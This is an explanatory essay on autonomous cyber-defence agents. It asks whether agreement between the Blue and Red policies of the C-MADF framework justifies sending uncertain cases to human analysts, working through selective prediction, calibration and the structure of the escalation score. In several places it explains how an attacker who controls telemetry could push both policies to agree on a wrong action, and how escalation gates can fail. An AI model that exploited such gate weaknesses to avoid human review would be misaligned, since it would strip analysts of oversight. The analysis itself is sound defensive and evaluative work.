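# Policy agreement as a trigger for human escalation in autonomous cyber defence: abstention thresholds and calibration under attack

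## Abstaining, escalating and being calibrated

Autonomous cyber defence is the use of software agents that watch a computer network, detect attacks on it and respond without waiting for a person. The field has no agreed definition yet. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute describe such agents as doing part of a human defender's job at the speed of the attacks. Human defenders work in a security operations centre (SOC), where they monitor an organisation's servers, websites and databases, investigate alerts and deal with incidents. An agent in a SOC reads telemetry (the logs, network flows, system events and performance figures that a network produces) and then acts. It might collect more evidence, block a flow (the traffic between two machines) or isolate a host (cut one machine off from the rest).

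Isolating a host stops an intruder who is using it, but it also stops whatever the machine was doing. If the machine controls pumps in a water plant, a defender who isolates it by mistake causes an outage. Leaving a compromised machine connected, however, lets the intruder keep using it. To balance these risks, the agent can act alone on clear cases and pass unclear ones to an analyst, which is called escalation. The value of escalation depends on how well the system picks the cases to pass on.

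CSET and the Turing Institute call reinforcement learning the leading way to build these agents. The agent tries out actions, usually in a simulated network, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives a probability π(a | s) to every available action a in each state s (a summary of what the agent has observed). In some state a policy might put 0.7 on isolating the host, 0.2 on collecting evidence and 0.1 on blocking a flow. The 0.7 reflects how strongly training favoured isolation in that state, not the probability that isolation is right.

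*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) presents the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF), which uses two policies at once. A Blue policy earns reward for stopping threats, and a Red policy earns reward for preventing unjustified action. Agreement between the two policies contributes to an Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS) between 0 and 1, and cases that score below a threshold go to a person. Zhang et al. say that the score supports "calibrated escalation". Evaluating that claim requires some ideas from selective prediction, the study of predictors that may abstain on some inputs.

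### A predictor and a gate

The basic object is a pair (f, g). The predictor f takes an input x and returns a decision f(x). The gate g returns 1 if the system should go ahead with that decision and 0 if it should abstain. In a SOC, x is the state of a case, f(x) is the action the agent would take, and a 0 from the gate sends the case to an analyst. Most gates compare a confidence score κ(x) with a threshold θ:

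$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Two numbers describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides on its own, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

$$\phi = E[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}$$

Here E is the average over all the cases the system will meet, Y is the correct decision, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Multiplying by g(X) leaves out any errors the agent would have made on escalated cases, and dividing by φ turns the remaining count into a rate. Leaving those errors out is fair only if the analyst gets the escalated cases right. Related work on learning to defer accounts for the analyst's own mistakes when training the gate.

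Neither selective risk nor coverage means much alone, because a system that escalates nearly everything can have a tiny selective risk and still be useless. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold rises gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows how selective risk changes as the system handles more decisions without a human.

### From cheque readers to deep networks

Two papers by C. K. Chow, both reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), set out an early form of abstention, which engineers then called the reject option. The first, from 1957, covers machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Worn print and electrical noise make some characters ambiguous, so Chow gave the machine an extra output meaning "reject". A crude rule rejects a character whenever the second-highest score is more than a preset fraction of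 the highest. The optimal rule rejects when the probability of the most likely character, given the signal, is too low. Chow proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors.

In the second paper, from 1970, rejected characters go to a rescan or to manual inspection, and the threshold depends on how harmful errors are relative to rejections. Chow observed that rejecting more characters seldom removes an equal number of errors, because the machine would have read some of those characters correctly. He also showed that, if the probabilities are right, one can calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, without checking any answers.

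Chow's result depends on the designer knowing the statistics of the characters and of the noise. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped this assumption and asked what can be guaranteed from a finite training sample. They adopted the term "selective classification" and gave the definitions of coverage and risk above. Their best-known strategy keeps every candidate classifier that fits the training data perfectly and decides a new case only when all of them agree. If the true rule is one of the candidates, it is among those agreeing, so the system's decisions are never wrong.

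This is about the clearest case of agreement proving correctness, but it requires that the labels contain no noise and that the true rule is in the set. Neither condition is guaranteed for two trained policies. The strategy can also reject too many inputs. With a finite set of candidates, the rejection rate falls in inverse proportion to the sample size, but for linear classifiers El-Yaniv and Wiener show that there is an input distribution on which any learner required to have zero risk must reject everything.

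Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the reject option to deep learning. As a confidence score, they used the largest output of a trained network's final layer, which turns the raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. They then set the threshold by searching over labelled cases. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network was right about 93.5% of the time when it classified every image. With a target of at most 1% error, the selective version classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The procedure's computed bound on the error rate holds with 99.9% probability, provided the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

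Many other abstention methods followed. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found no clear winner, with most differences not statistically significant. A SOC therefore can't choose a method on reputation and needs to test any candidate on the decisions that method will gate.

### Ten cases

Suppose an agent has handled ten cases and an analyst has since checked which decisions were right. The table lists the cases from highest score to lowest. The third and fourth columns give the coverage and selective risk when the threshold is just low enough to accept that case and every case above it.

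| Score | Decision | Coverage | Selective risk | Halved score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% | 0.490 |
| 0.96 | right | 20% | 0% | 0.480 |
| 0.94 | right | 30% | 0% | 0.470 |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 0% | 0.460 |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 0% | 0.450 |
| 0.88 | right | 60% | 0% | 0.440 |
| 0.82 | right | 70% | 0% | 0.410 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 80% | 12.5% | 0.300 |
| 0.55 | right | 90% | 11.1% | 0.275 |
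| 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 20% | 0.225 |

A threshold of 0.8 accepts seven of the ten cases, for 70% coverage and no errors. Accepting all ten gives a 20% error rate. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, rises slightly when the number accepted drops from nine to eight, even though it falls overall, because the dropped case was correct.

The usual one-number summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over every coverage level. In the form that Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, use, with n cases in order of score,

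$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right)$$

For the ten cases, the AURC is about 0.044. It would be 0.031 if the two errors had the lowest scores, and a random order gives 0.20 on average. Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking gives 0.031 because the agent made two errors, so AURC depends on both how often the agent errs and how well the score finds the errors. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a standard measure of ranking quality, isolates the ranking. It is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong decision in which the right one scores higher, which here is 15 of 16.

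A classifier can be very accurate yet poor at ranking its predictions by how likely they are to be correct. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) found this problem in some of the 84 image classifiers it studied. One of these could not get below 5% error at any coverage, while another reached 2% error at 61.9% coverage. A simple rescaling of the first network's raw outputs, which changed only the score used by the gate and required no retraining, brought it to 2% error at 55.3% coverage. The paper also warns that when two risk-coverage curves cross, AURC can favour the system that is worse at the intended coverage.

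### What calibration adds

The last column halves every score. The order stays the same, so the risk-coverage curve, the AURC and the AUROC don't change. A threshold of 0.4 now accepts the same seven cases that 0.8 did. But an operator who leaves the threshold at 0.8 gets no automation, and anyone who reads the top score as a probability will think the agent's most confident decision has only about an even chance of being correct.

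The halving destroyed calibration, the property that among cases scored s, a share s of the decisions is correct. Minderer and colleagues give an example in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Of all the cases to which a model assigns some label with probability 0.3, about 30% should have that label. A reliability diagram groups cases into bins by score and plots the share of correct decisions in each bin against the bin's average score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) traces the diagram to work by Murphy and Winkler in 1977.

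Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a number. With N cases in M bins of equal width,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of correct decisions in bin m and conf is the average score. Take two bins for the ten cases, split at 0.5. The lower bin holds one wrong decision with a score of 0.45, and contributes 0.045. The upper bin holds nine decisions, eight of them right, with an average score of 0.839, and contributes another 0.045. The total is 0.09. After halving, all ten cases fall in the lower bin with an average score of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.80, so the ECE jumps to 0.40. (With five bins the original scores would give 0.12, so the number depends somewhat on the binning.) Guo and colleagues, who made ECE popular in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), credit it to Naeini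 and colleagues. They also recommend looking at the worst single bin where the stakes are high.

A low ECE does not make a score useful for escalation. Eusebi and colleagues point out that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. If each of the ten cases had a score of 0.80, calibration would be perfect, but the gate could only accept all of them or none. Cattelan and Silva note that tuning a model for calibration can harm its selective performance.

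Calibration is still useful because it lets an operator choose a threshold without labelling any cases. If the scores are calibrated and the system accepts only cases scoring at least 0.95, its selective risk is at most 5%. Chow's 1970 result works the same way. If a score ranks cases well but is uncalibrated, the operator needs labelled cases to set the threshold.

### Where the doubt comes from

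A low score can have more than one cause. The literature separates aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the evidence itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or a badly specified model. Suppose someone logs in to a server at night with an administrator's valid password. The uncertainty is aleatoric if the logs look identical whether that person is the administrator or a thief, because a model could not learn to tell them apart from more logs of the same kind. If an alert comes from a type of industrial controller that never appeared in training, the uncertainty is epistemic. The evidence may be clear to someone who knows the device, and more data would reduce the model's uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues describe disagreement between their policies as exposing epistemic uncertainty, but two policies could also disagree about the night-time login, where the uncertainty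 is aleatoric.

Adversarial ambiguity is uncertainty that an attacker deliberately creates by altering what the defender observes. In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker controls part of the telemetry and can drop, delay, replay or inject records. The result may resemble ordinary noisy evidence to the agent, but ordinary noise does not change in response to the gate. Suppose 1 in 100 logins matching a certain pattern was malicious last year, and the agent correctly scores "leave it alone" at 0.99. An attacker who discovers that the pattern gets through will use it repeatedly, and the 0.99 will become wrong even though the agent has not changed. Coverage, selective risk and ECE are all averages over a population of cases, and here the attacker partly determines that population.

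Zhang and colleagues base their claim of calibrated escalation on the ETS rising steadily with the sufficiency of the evidence and the agreement between the two policies. Calibration and ranking quality, however, depend on how a score relates to whether the decision was right. How well does agreement between two policies indicate a correct decision, first on ordinary traffic and then against an attacker who wants them to agree on the wrong action?

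## How the escalation score is built from two policies

In C-MADF, agreement between the Blue and Red policies is only one of nine quantities that make up the ETS. Two earlier stages also limit the actions the policies can disagree about. The system first learns a causal graph from past telemetry, then turns the graph into a roadmap of permitted steps. Zhang and colleagues do this offline and suggest repeating it weekly for stable industrial networks, and daily or after a marked change for office networks.

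### A causal graph from telemetry

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In C-MADF the variables describe running processes, system calls, logins and network flows. The graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Zhang and colleagues use a causal graph because events often occur together without either causing the other, and an attacker who controls some of the logs can create such coincidences. For example, a surge in traffic that no program caused would not match the learned pattern, and the system could flag it.

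They learn the graph with the PC algorithm or with FCI, a related algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* divides PC into four steps. The algorithm first joins every pair of variables with a line. It then deletes the line between any two variables that are independent given the values of some others. Next, it looks for a three-variable pattern that reveals the direction of two arrows. Finally, it adds directions to other lines where it can.

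When a program starts, opens a connection and sends data, the start and the transfer are correlated in the logs. But once an analyst knows whether the connection opened, knowing that the program started doesn't help predict the transfer, so PC deletes the line between those two. It keeps the lines between program and connection and between connection and transfer, but without arrows, because the same independence would hold if the chain ran backwards or if the middle variable caused both of the others, as Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) explain in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. PC can determine the direction when two unrelated causes share an effect. For example, if backups and software updates both raise a machine's traffic, the two may be unrelated overall yet related among machines with heavy traffic, where ruling out one makes the other more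 likely. PC then points both arrows at traffic.

PC therefore usually returns a graph in which some lines have no direction, but the pseudocode for C-MADF ends with a DAG, in which every line has one. Zhang and colleagues let designers add background knowledge, such as that a process must start before it can send traffic, and this can settle the direction of some lines. They don't explain what happens to the rest. This matters because the roadmap depends on which variables cause which.

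The graph also depends on a long series of statistical tests. PC assumes that these tests give correct results, which Averin and colleagues consider its most fragile assumption in practice. A test that wrongly finds a dependence (a Type I error) leaves a false line in the graph. A test that misses a dependence (a Type II error) deletes a true line and can make nearby arrows point the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues swap these two labels when they describe how to choose the significance level, which they set between 0.01 and 0.05. An engineer who followed their description and lowered the level to protect true lines would delete more of them.

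Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested such methods on a benchmark of cloud software failures. Each failure came with a 30-minute window of data, or roughly 30 measurements of each metric, and PC gave unstable graphs with so few. On one part of the benchmark, PC, FCI and two other methods ranked the faulty component in their top three less often than a simple control based on the largest anomaly. C-MADF learns from longer histories, so its graphs may well be steadier. Zhang and colleagues also allow for some wrong arrows in the graph. They assume that the share of wrong arrows is bounded, but report no estimate of it.

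### The roadmap

The roadmap is a second graph, whose nodes are stages of an investigation, such as alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution. Designers first list which stages can sensibly follow which. The system then allows a step from one stage to the next only if the variables marked in the causal graph as necessary causes are in place. In the paper's example, an agent can't go from the initial alert to "Threat Mitigated" without first collecting evidence.

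A fixed list of stages gives an auditor a record of permitted steps to check, and makes it easier to prove properties of the system because it limits the possible paths. But, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, such a list may not suit an attack that nobody foresaw.

The roadmap can also force the two policies to agree. The system gives zero probability to any of the 18 actions that the roadmap forbids in the current state. If only one action remains, both policies must put all their probability on it, so their agreement doesn't indicate whether the action is right. A SOC that studies agreement should therefore record how many actions were allowed in each case.

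Each step on the roadmap has a confidence score from the causal discovery stage. Steps with weak causal evidence stay available but call for closer monitoring and possibly escalation. One of the paper's tables lists these confidence scores as an input to the ETS, but none of the nine terms in the ETS includes them, so a case can have a high ETS even if it relies on a doubtful causal link.

### Two policies with different rewards

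Both policies are neural networks of the same design. Each takes 256 numbers that summarise host activity, network activity and the progress of the investigation, and passes them through three hidden layers. For each action a, the network estimates a value Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking that action in state s and continuing from there, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The two networks have separate weights and separate replay buffers, which store past experience. Zhang and colleagues keep the design identical so that any difference in behaviour comes from the rewards, which the table summarises.

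| Event | Blue policy | Red policy |
|---|---|---|
| Threat stopped | Large reward if the required evidence steps came first | Small reward, only with sufficient evidence |
| Unjustified disruptive action | Penalty in proportion to the disruption | Large reward for opposing it, penalty for not challenging it |
| Gathering evidence | Reward for reducing uncertainty | Reward for demanding more when uncertainty is high, penalty for accepting unsupported claims |
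| Each extra step | Small penalty | Smaller penalty |
| Step off the roadmap | Penalty | Same penalty |
| Escalation | Nothing or a small penalty | Reward if high uncertainty justified it |

If a workstation starts sending data to an unfamiliar address at night, the Blue policy may favour isolating it at once, because it receives a large reward for stopping a theft. The Red policy receives a small reward for that and a large one for preventing a needless outage, so it may favour collecting more evidence. Pairing them is sensible because a single policy with a large reward for stopping threats can learn to act on thin evidence, which an attacker can exploit by planting misleading records. In the paper's own tests, removing either policy led to more false alarms.

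Some of the disagreement between the policies comes from their rewards. The Red policy earns reward for opposing actions and for justified escalations under high uncertainty. C-MADF measures that uncertainty partly by the gap between the policies, which the Red policy can widen by choosing differently. The escalation reward applies only when the escalation was correct, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain how correctness is determined during training. They also describe the rewards with words such as "large" and "small" instead of giving numbers.

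The choice of reward can greatly affect how many machines are compromised. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared dense rewards, which add up many hand-chosen bonuses and penalties, with sparse rewards, which are given only in a few states, such as when no machine is compromised. In an abstract simulator with networks of 2 to 50 machines, the best sparse reward led to an average of 2.0 compromised machines, against 6.2 for a complex dense reward. In a more realistic network of 13 hosts, the gap was much smaller, with 1.29 for the sparse reward and 1.41 for the dense one, and the sparse reward did worse in the worst 5% of runs (3.11 against 2.02).

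Bates and colleagues' results show that a hand-built reward can steer an agent away from what the defender wants, and C-MADF has two such rewards. Changing the size of one bonus could change which cases the policies disagree about, and so which cases reach a person. The evidence is indirect, because Bates and colleagues didn't test pairs of policies. They also think sparse rewards work well partly because their simulations start with a clean network, while a C-MADF investigation starts with an alert.

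### Measuring how far the policies differ

C-MADF compares the two policies' preferences over all the permitted actions and calls the result the Policy Divergence Score, D. Zhang and colleagues offer several ways to compute it. One is total variation distance:

$$D(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl|\pi_B(a \mid s) - \pi_R(a \mid s)\bigr|$$

Here π_B and π_R are the probabilities that the Blue and Red policies give to each action. For the workstation, the Blue policy might put 0.7 on isolating it, 0.2 on collecting evidence and 0.1 on blocking the flow, while the Red policy might put 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 on the same actions. The absolute differences are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and D is half their sum, or 0.5. D ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common.

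Two policies can have a small D and still choose different actions. If one policy splits its probability 0.51 to 0.49 between two actions and the other splits it 0.49 to 0.51, their first choices differ but D is only 0.02. D is 0 when two policies spread their probability evenly over every action, even though neither has a preference.

Another option in the paper is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It gives about 0.63 for the workstation and has no upper limit. The third option measures the straight-line distance between the two policies' lists of Q values, rather than comparing probabilities. This is risky because the policies learn from different rewards. Suppose the Blue policy values three actions at 10, 4 and 3, and the Red policy values them at 2, 1 and 0.5. Both rank the actions in the same order, but the distance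 is 8.9. If one policy values two actions at 1.0 and 0.9 and the other values them at 0.9 and 1.0, the policies prefer different actions but the distance is only 0.14. Zhang and colleagues suggest this measure for systems that learn values, as C-MADF does, but they don't specify which measure their experiments used.

### Clarity, Completeness and Confidence

The ETS is a weighted average of three parts:

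$$\text{ETS}(s) = w_1\,\text{Clarity}(s) + w_2\,\text{Completeness}(s) + w_3\,\text{Confidence}(s)$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and each part is a weighted average of three terms between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues combine the terms into one number to give an operator under pressure a clear signal for whether to go ahead. A score with several terms can also reflect problems that agreement alone would not show, such as a case unlike anything in the policies' training data.

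Clarity concerns the explanation for the recommended action, the one the Blue policy rates highest. Its first term is high when a few inputs account for most of the decision, as measured by feature attributions, which divide responsibility for a decision among the inputs. The second is high when a simple linear formula closely matches the Blue policy's values for similar cases, so a simple explanation is also accurate. The third is high when small changes to the inputs do not change the ranking of the top actions.

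Completeness is meant to capture how much evidence and experience lies behind the decision. Its first term is the share of states in the replay buffer that closely resemble the current one. The buffer holds up to 500,000 records, so a thousand close matches in a full buffer would be a share of only 0.002, and the term needs further scaling to have any influence. The second term is the entropy of the Blue policy's actions on slightly altered versions of the case, which is zero if one action has all the probability and highest if all actions are equally likely. The third term is high when the attributions involve a variety of inputs.

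Confidence has the following form:

$$\text{Confidence}(s) = \gamma_1 M(s) + \gamma_2\, e^{-\text{Var}(Q_B)} + \gamma_3\, e^{-D(s)}$$

M is the softmax margin, which normally means the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely actions. The middle term falls as the recommended action's estimated value varies more across resamples of the data. The last term is 1 when the policies agree completely and falls as they diverge.

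Only this last term involves the Red policy. The other eight describe the Blue policy, its explanations or past experience. The ETS can therefore be high because the Blue policy looks stable and well supported, with little contribution from the Red policy.

### How much disagreement costs

The following example assumes equal weights throughout and total variation distance as the measure of divergence. Clarity and Completeness are both 0.90, the softmax margin is 0.90 and the variance term is 0.95. If the policies agree completely, e^(−D) is 1, so

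$$\text{Confidence} = \frac{0.90 + 0.95 + 1}{3} = 0.95, \qquad \text{ETS} = \frac{0.90 + 0.90 + 0.95}{3} \approx 0.92$$

If they disagree completely, D is 1 and e^(−D) is about 0.37:

$$\text{Confidence} = \frac{0.90 + 0.95 + 0.37}{3} \approx 0.74, \qquad \text{ETS} = \frac{0.90 + 0.90 + 0.74}{3} \approx 0.85$$

The largest possible disagreement lowers the score by just 0.07. The paper illustrates a case with an ETS of 0.82 that goes ahead without a human check. At the same threshold, the case in the example would also go ahead, because the other terms outweigh the disagreement.

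Different weights could change this. With total variation distance, going from full agreement to complete disagreement lowers the ETS by about 0.63 × w₃ × γ₃. A drop of 0.2 might require Confidence to carry half the total weight and the divergence term to make up nearly two-thirds of Confidence.

Indices that rank countries by, for example, innovation or quality of life have the same problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that in a weighted sum, a surplus in one dimension can offset a deficit in another. The weights determine how much of one dimension offsets a loss in another, though people tend to read them as measures of importance. Geometric averages, which multiply the components, allow less compensation. In the example, however, using them for both Confidence and the ETS would only lower the score under complete disagreement from 0.85 to 0.82,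 because the divergence term never falls below 0.37. For cases where a surplus in one dimension should never offset a deficit in another, the OECD recommends a method that allows no compensation.

C-MADF does have such a rule outside the ETS. It escalates a case when either of two conditions holds:

$$\text{ETS}(s) < \tau_{\text{escalate}} \quad \text{or} \quad D(s) > \tau_{\text{div}}$$

The second condition, the divergence trigger, escalates the complete disagreement in the example at any threshold below 1, whatever the ETS is. Disagreement therefore leads to escalation mainly through this trigger. With a threshold of 0.5 and equal weights, disagreement can lower the ETS by at most 0.04 in the cases the trigger does not escalate. An operator who removed the trigger because the ETS already includes divergence would lose most of the protection against disagreement.

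This either/or design has a precedent in robotics. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that passes control of a robot to a person if the situation is too novel or the risk of failure is too high. The system measures novelty by how much several policies differ in their proposed actions, and risk by a learned estimate of the chance of failing. Novelty and risk need separate thresholds because a familiar situation can still be hard, as when a robot brings a fork close to someone's mouth. The risk estimate is also unreliable in unfamiliar situations, so a low estimate shouldn't cancel out high novelty.

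The same reasoning supports keeping D separate from the ETS, but disagreement means something different in C-MADF. The policies that Hoque and colleagues compare all learn to imitate the same human, from different random samples of the demonstrations. They probably differ because they lack relevant examples, and more examples should bring them into agreement. C-MADF's policies pursue different goals, so they can keep disagreeing however much data they have. Their divergence combines epistemic uncertainty about the case with a conflict over how much disruption is acceptable, and an analyst may need to see cases of either kind.

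Two triggers also make the workload harder to predict. If each one alone would escalate 5% of cases, together they escalate between 5% and 10%, depending on how much they overlap.

### Gaps in the specification

Zhang and colleagues define the ETS twice, in formulas and in pseudocode, and the two versions differ in several places. In the table, H is entropy.

| Quantity | Formula | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
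| Concentration of attributions | 1 − H ÷ log(number of inputs) | 1 − H |
| Variety of actions in similar cases | H ÷ log(number of actions) | H |
| Decisiveness of the Blue policy | Softmax margin | 1 ÷ policy temperature |
| Stability of the estimated value | e^(−Var) | 1 ÷ (1 + Var) |
| Agreement | e^(−D) | 1 ÷ (1 + D) |
| Final score | Weighted average | Weighted average, then rescaled |

Some of these differences are small. With the pseudocode's agreement term, complete disagreement in the worked example lowers the score by 0.06 instead of 0.07. Others would make the score unusable. If the attributions spread evenly over all 256 inputs, the first term is 0 in the formula but about −4.5 in the pseudocode. The temperature in the third row controls how sharply a policy favours its best action. If the designer fixes it, the term is the same for every case and can't help distinguish them.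 The paper calls its formula for Clarity "a representative formulation", so the published equations may be only a guide to the code.

The rescaling in the last row keeps the cases in the same order but can stretch the distances between them, which limits what one can conclude from the worked example. One possible setting, a logistic curve centred on 0.80 with a scale of 0.05, would turn 0.92 and 0.85 into about 0.91 and 0.72. A threshold between those two rescaled values would catch the disagreement. Without the actual setting, nobody can tell whether the paper's 0.82 is a score before or after rescaling.

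A deeper problem is that some terms offset each other. Completeness rises when the Blue policy spreads its probability over many actions in similar cases, while the softmax margin in Confidence rises when the policy concentrates on one. With equal weights, a policy that goes from complete indecision to complete certainty gains as much on one term as it loses on the other. Likewise, Clarity rises when attributions concentrate on a few inputs, while Completeness rises with variety among them. The formula calculates the entropy term from the Blue policy's current preferences, which don't show what it has tried. One of the paper's tables instead describes the term as the variety of actions observed in similar past states. That measure could be defended, because a system that has tried several responses knows more about the alternatives.

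The conflict affects the worked example too. With 18 actions and a softmax margin of 0.90, the entropy term can't exceed about 0.20 if the Blue policy behaves similarly on nearby cases. Completeness would then be at most 0.73, not 0.90. The ETS would be about 0.86 with full agreement and 0.79 with complete disagreement, so the case might or might not pass. Complete disagreement would still lower the ETS by 0.07, because the drop depends only on the last term of Confidence.

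It's also unclear whether the ETS always scores the action the system takes. The score is for the Blue policy's top choice, but in the pseudocode each policy samples an action from its probabilities, and an arbitration step that the paper never defines picks which one to carry out. If that step picks the Red policy's proposal, the system could isolate or spare a machine based on a score for a different action.

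The order of operations is a more serious problem for a live network. In the incident-handling pseudocode, the system will "simulate or execute" the chosen action, observe the result, and only then compute the ETS and check both triggers. If it executes the action, a machine may already be offline by the time the case reaches an analyst. If it only simulates the action, the check comes in time, but the pseudocode has no later step that executes an approved action. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues write that high divergence suspends autonomous execution, so they clearly intend the check to come first. The check can easily be moved before the action, since neither D nor any term of the ETS requires the action's result.

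The pseudocode also has only two outcomes, continuing or escalating, but the discussion of the experiments describes a middle band of scores where the system collects more evidence. Zhang and colleagues fit the three main weights to labelled scenarios but don't report the fitted values, the weights inside each part or either threshold. A reader therefore can't use the paper alone to compute the ETS for a case or work out how much disagreement triggers escalation.

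## Checking whether agreement means being right

When the Blue and Red policies choose the same action, they are either both right or making the same mistake. Agreement is good evidence that they are right only if shared mistakes are rare, which we can't tell from the agreement rate alone. Suppose two decision-makers each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong. Their disagreement rate can be anywhere from zero, if they fail on the same cases, to 20%, twice the error rate, if they fail on entirely different ones.

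In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal reported that two neural networks trained on separate samples of data disagree about as often as each one errs. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same pattern for networks trained on the same data, and proved that the two rates are equal on average under a certain condition. If that condition held in a security operations centre, an operator could estimate a system's error rate by counting disagreements, without labelling any cases.

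### When disagreement equals error

Training a network involves chance because the initial weights are random, the examples arrive in a random order, and the training data are a sample. Running the same procedure many times therefore produces slightly different networks, which together are called an ensemble. Jiang and colleagues use the condition that this ensemble is class-wise calibrated. This means that among all inputs for which a share q of the networks chooses a given class, a share q actually belongs to that class.

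If that holds, then

$$E[\text{Dis}(h,h')] = E[\text{Err}(h)]$$

where h and h′ are two networks drawn independently from the pool, Dis is the share of inputs on which they disagree, and Err is the share that one network gets wrong. The average E runs over the random draws.

The proof is short for two classes, which here can be "isolate" and "leave alone". Take all the cases in which a share q of the pool chooses to isolate. Two random networks disagree if one isolates and the other doesn't, which can happen in two ways:

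$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

By calibration, isolating is correct in a share q of these cases, and a random network gets those wrong with probability 1 − q. Leaving the machine alone is correct in the other 1 − q, and a random network gets those wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q. The two rates match at every value of q, so they match over all the cases.

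The proof works because calibration makes the correct answer behave like a prediction from one more network in the pool. Two networks therefore disagree with each other as often as a network disagrees with the correct answer.

This is a statement about averages, and two networks can still agree on many wrong answers. At q = 0.9, two networks disagree on 18% of cases and each is wrong on 18%. They agree on the other 82%, but they agree on the wrong answer in 9% of all cases, so about 11% of their agreed decisions are wrong.

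The equality can hold even when the majority is wrong more often in cases with more agreement. Jiang and colleagues construct an example to show that the equality doesn't imply calibration. In SOC terms, 10% of the networks vote to isolate a machine in half of the cases, and 20% do so in the other half. The expected disagreement is 25%. Suppose isolating is correct in a quarter of the cases where 10% vote for it and in none of the cases where 20% do. The expected error is then also 25%. The majority always votes to leave the machine alone, so it is wrong only in some of the cases with less dissent. An operator who escalated the cases with more dissent would send people only cases that the majority gets right.

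### What the networks did in practice

Jiang and colleagues tested the result on image classifiers. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained 100 networks of the same design with 10,000 training images, varying one or two sources of randomness at a time. The error rates are high partly because the training set is small.

| What differed between networks | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
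|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 0.679 | 0.695 | 0.130 |
| Training data only | 0.682 | 0.698 | 0.135 |
| Initial weights only | 0.681 | 0.595 | 0.382 |
| Order of the data only | 0.679 | 0.588 | 0.393 |

The last column gives the sum of the gaps between the share of votes for a class and how often that class is correct. Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement and error can't differ by more than this amount on average, although the bound is loose. With only the initial weights varied, the actual difference is about 0.09.

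Networks trained on different data disagreed slightly more often than they erred, but networks trained on the same data disagreed noticeably less often, so estimating their error rate from their disagreements would make them look more accurate than they were. C-MADF could have the same problem, because its two policies learn from largely the same experience. Zhang and colleagues' training pseudocode stores the same sequence of events in both policies' replay buffers.

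A gate also needs disagreement to be a reliable guide to error in individual cases. The networks disagreed more often than they erred on some images and less often on others. These differences roughly cancelled over the whole test set, which helps when estimating an overall error rate but not when deciding about a particular machine.

The match between disagreement and error can fail badly on unfamiliar data. Jiang and colleagues also used PACS, a dataset of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They took networks already trained on a large general image collection and trained them further on one style. The networks trained on photographs misclassified 2.5% of new photographs and disagreed with each other on 3.2%. They misclassified 67% of cartoons but disagreed on only 21%.

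These figures limit how often the agreed answers could have been wrong. Whenever two networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong. On photographs, this accounts for enough of the total error that fewer than 1% of the agreed answers could have been wrong. On cartoons, disagreements can account for at most 21 of the 67 percentage points of error. At least 46 points must come from the 79% of images on which the networks agreed, so at least 58% of the agreed answers were wrong. A gate that accepted agreed answers would have worked well on photographs, but on cartoons it would have accepted answers for most of the images, and most of those answers would have been wrong.

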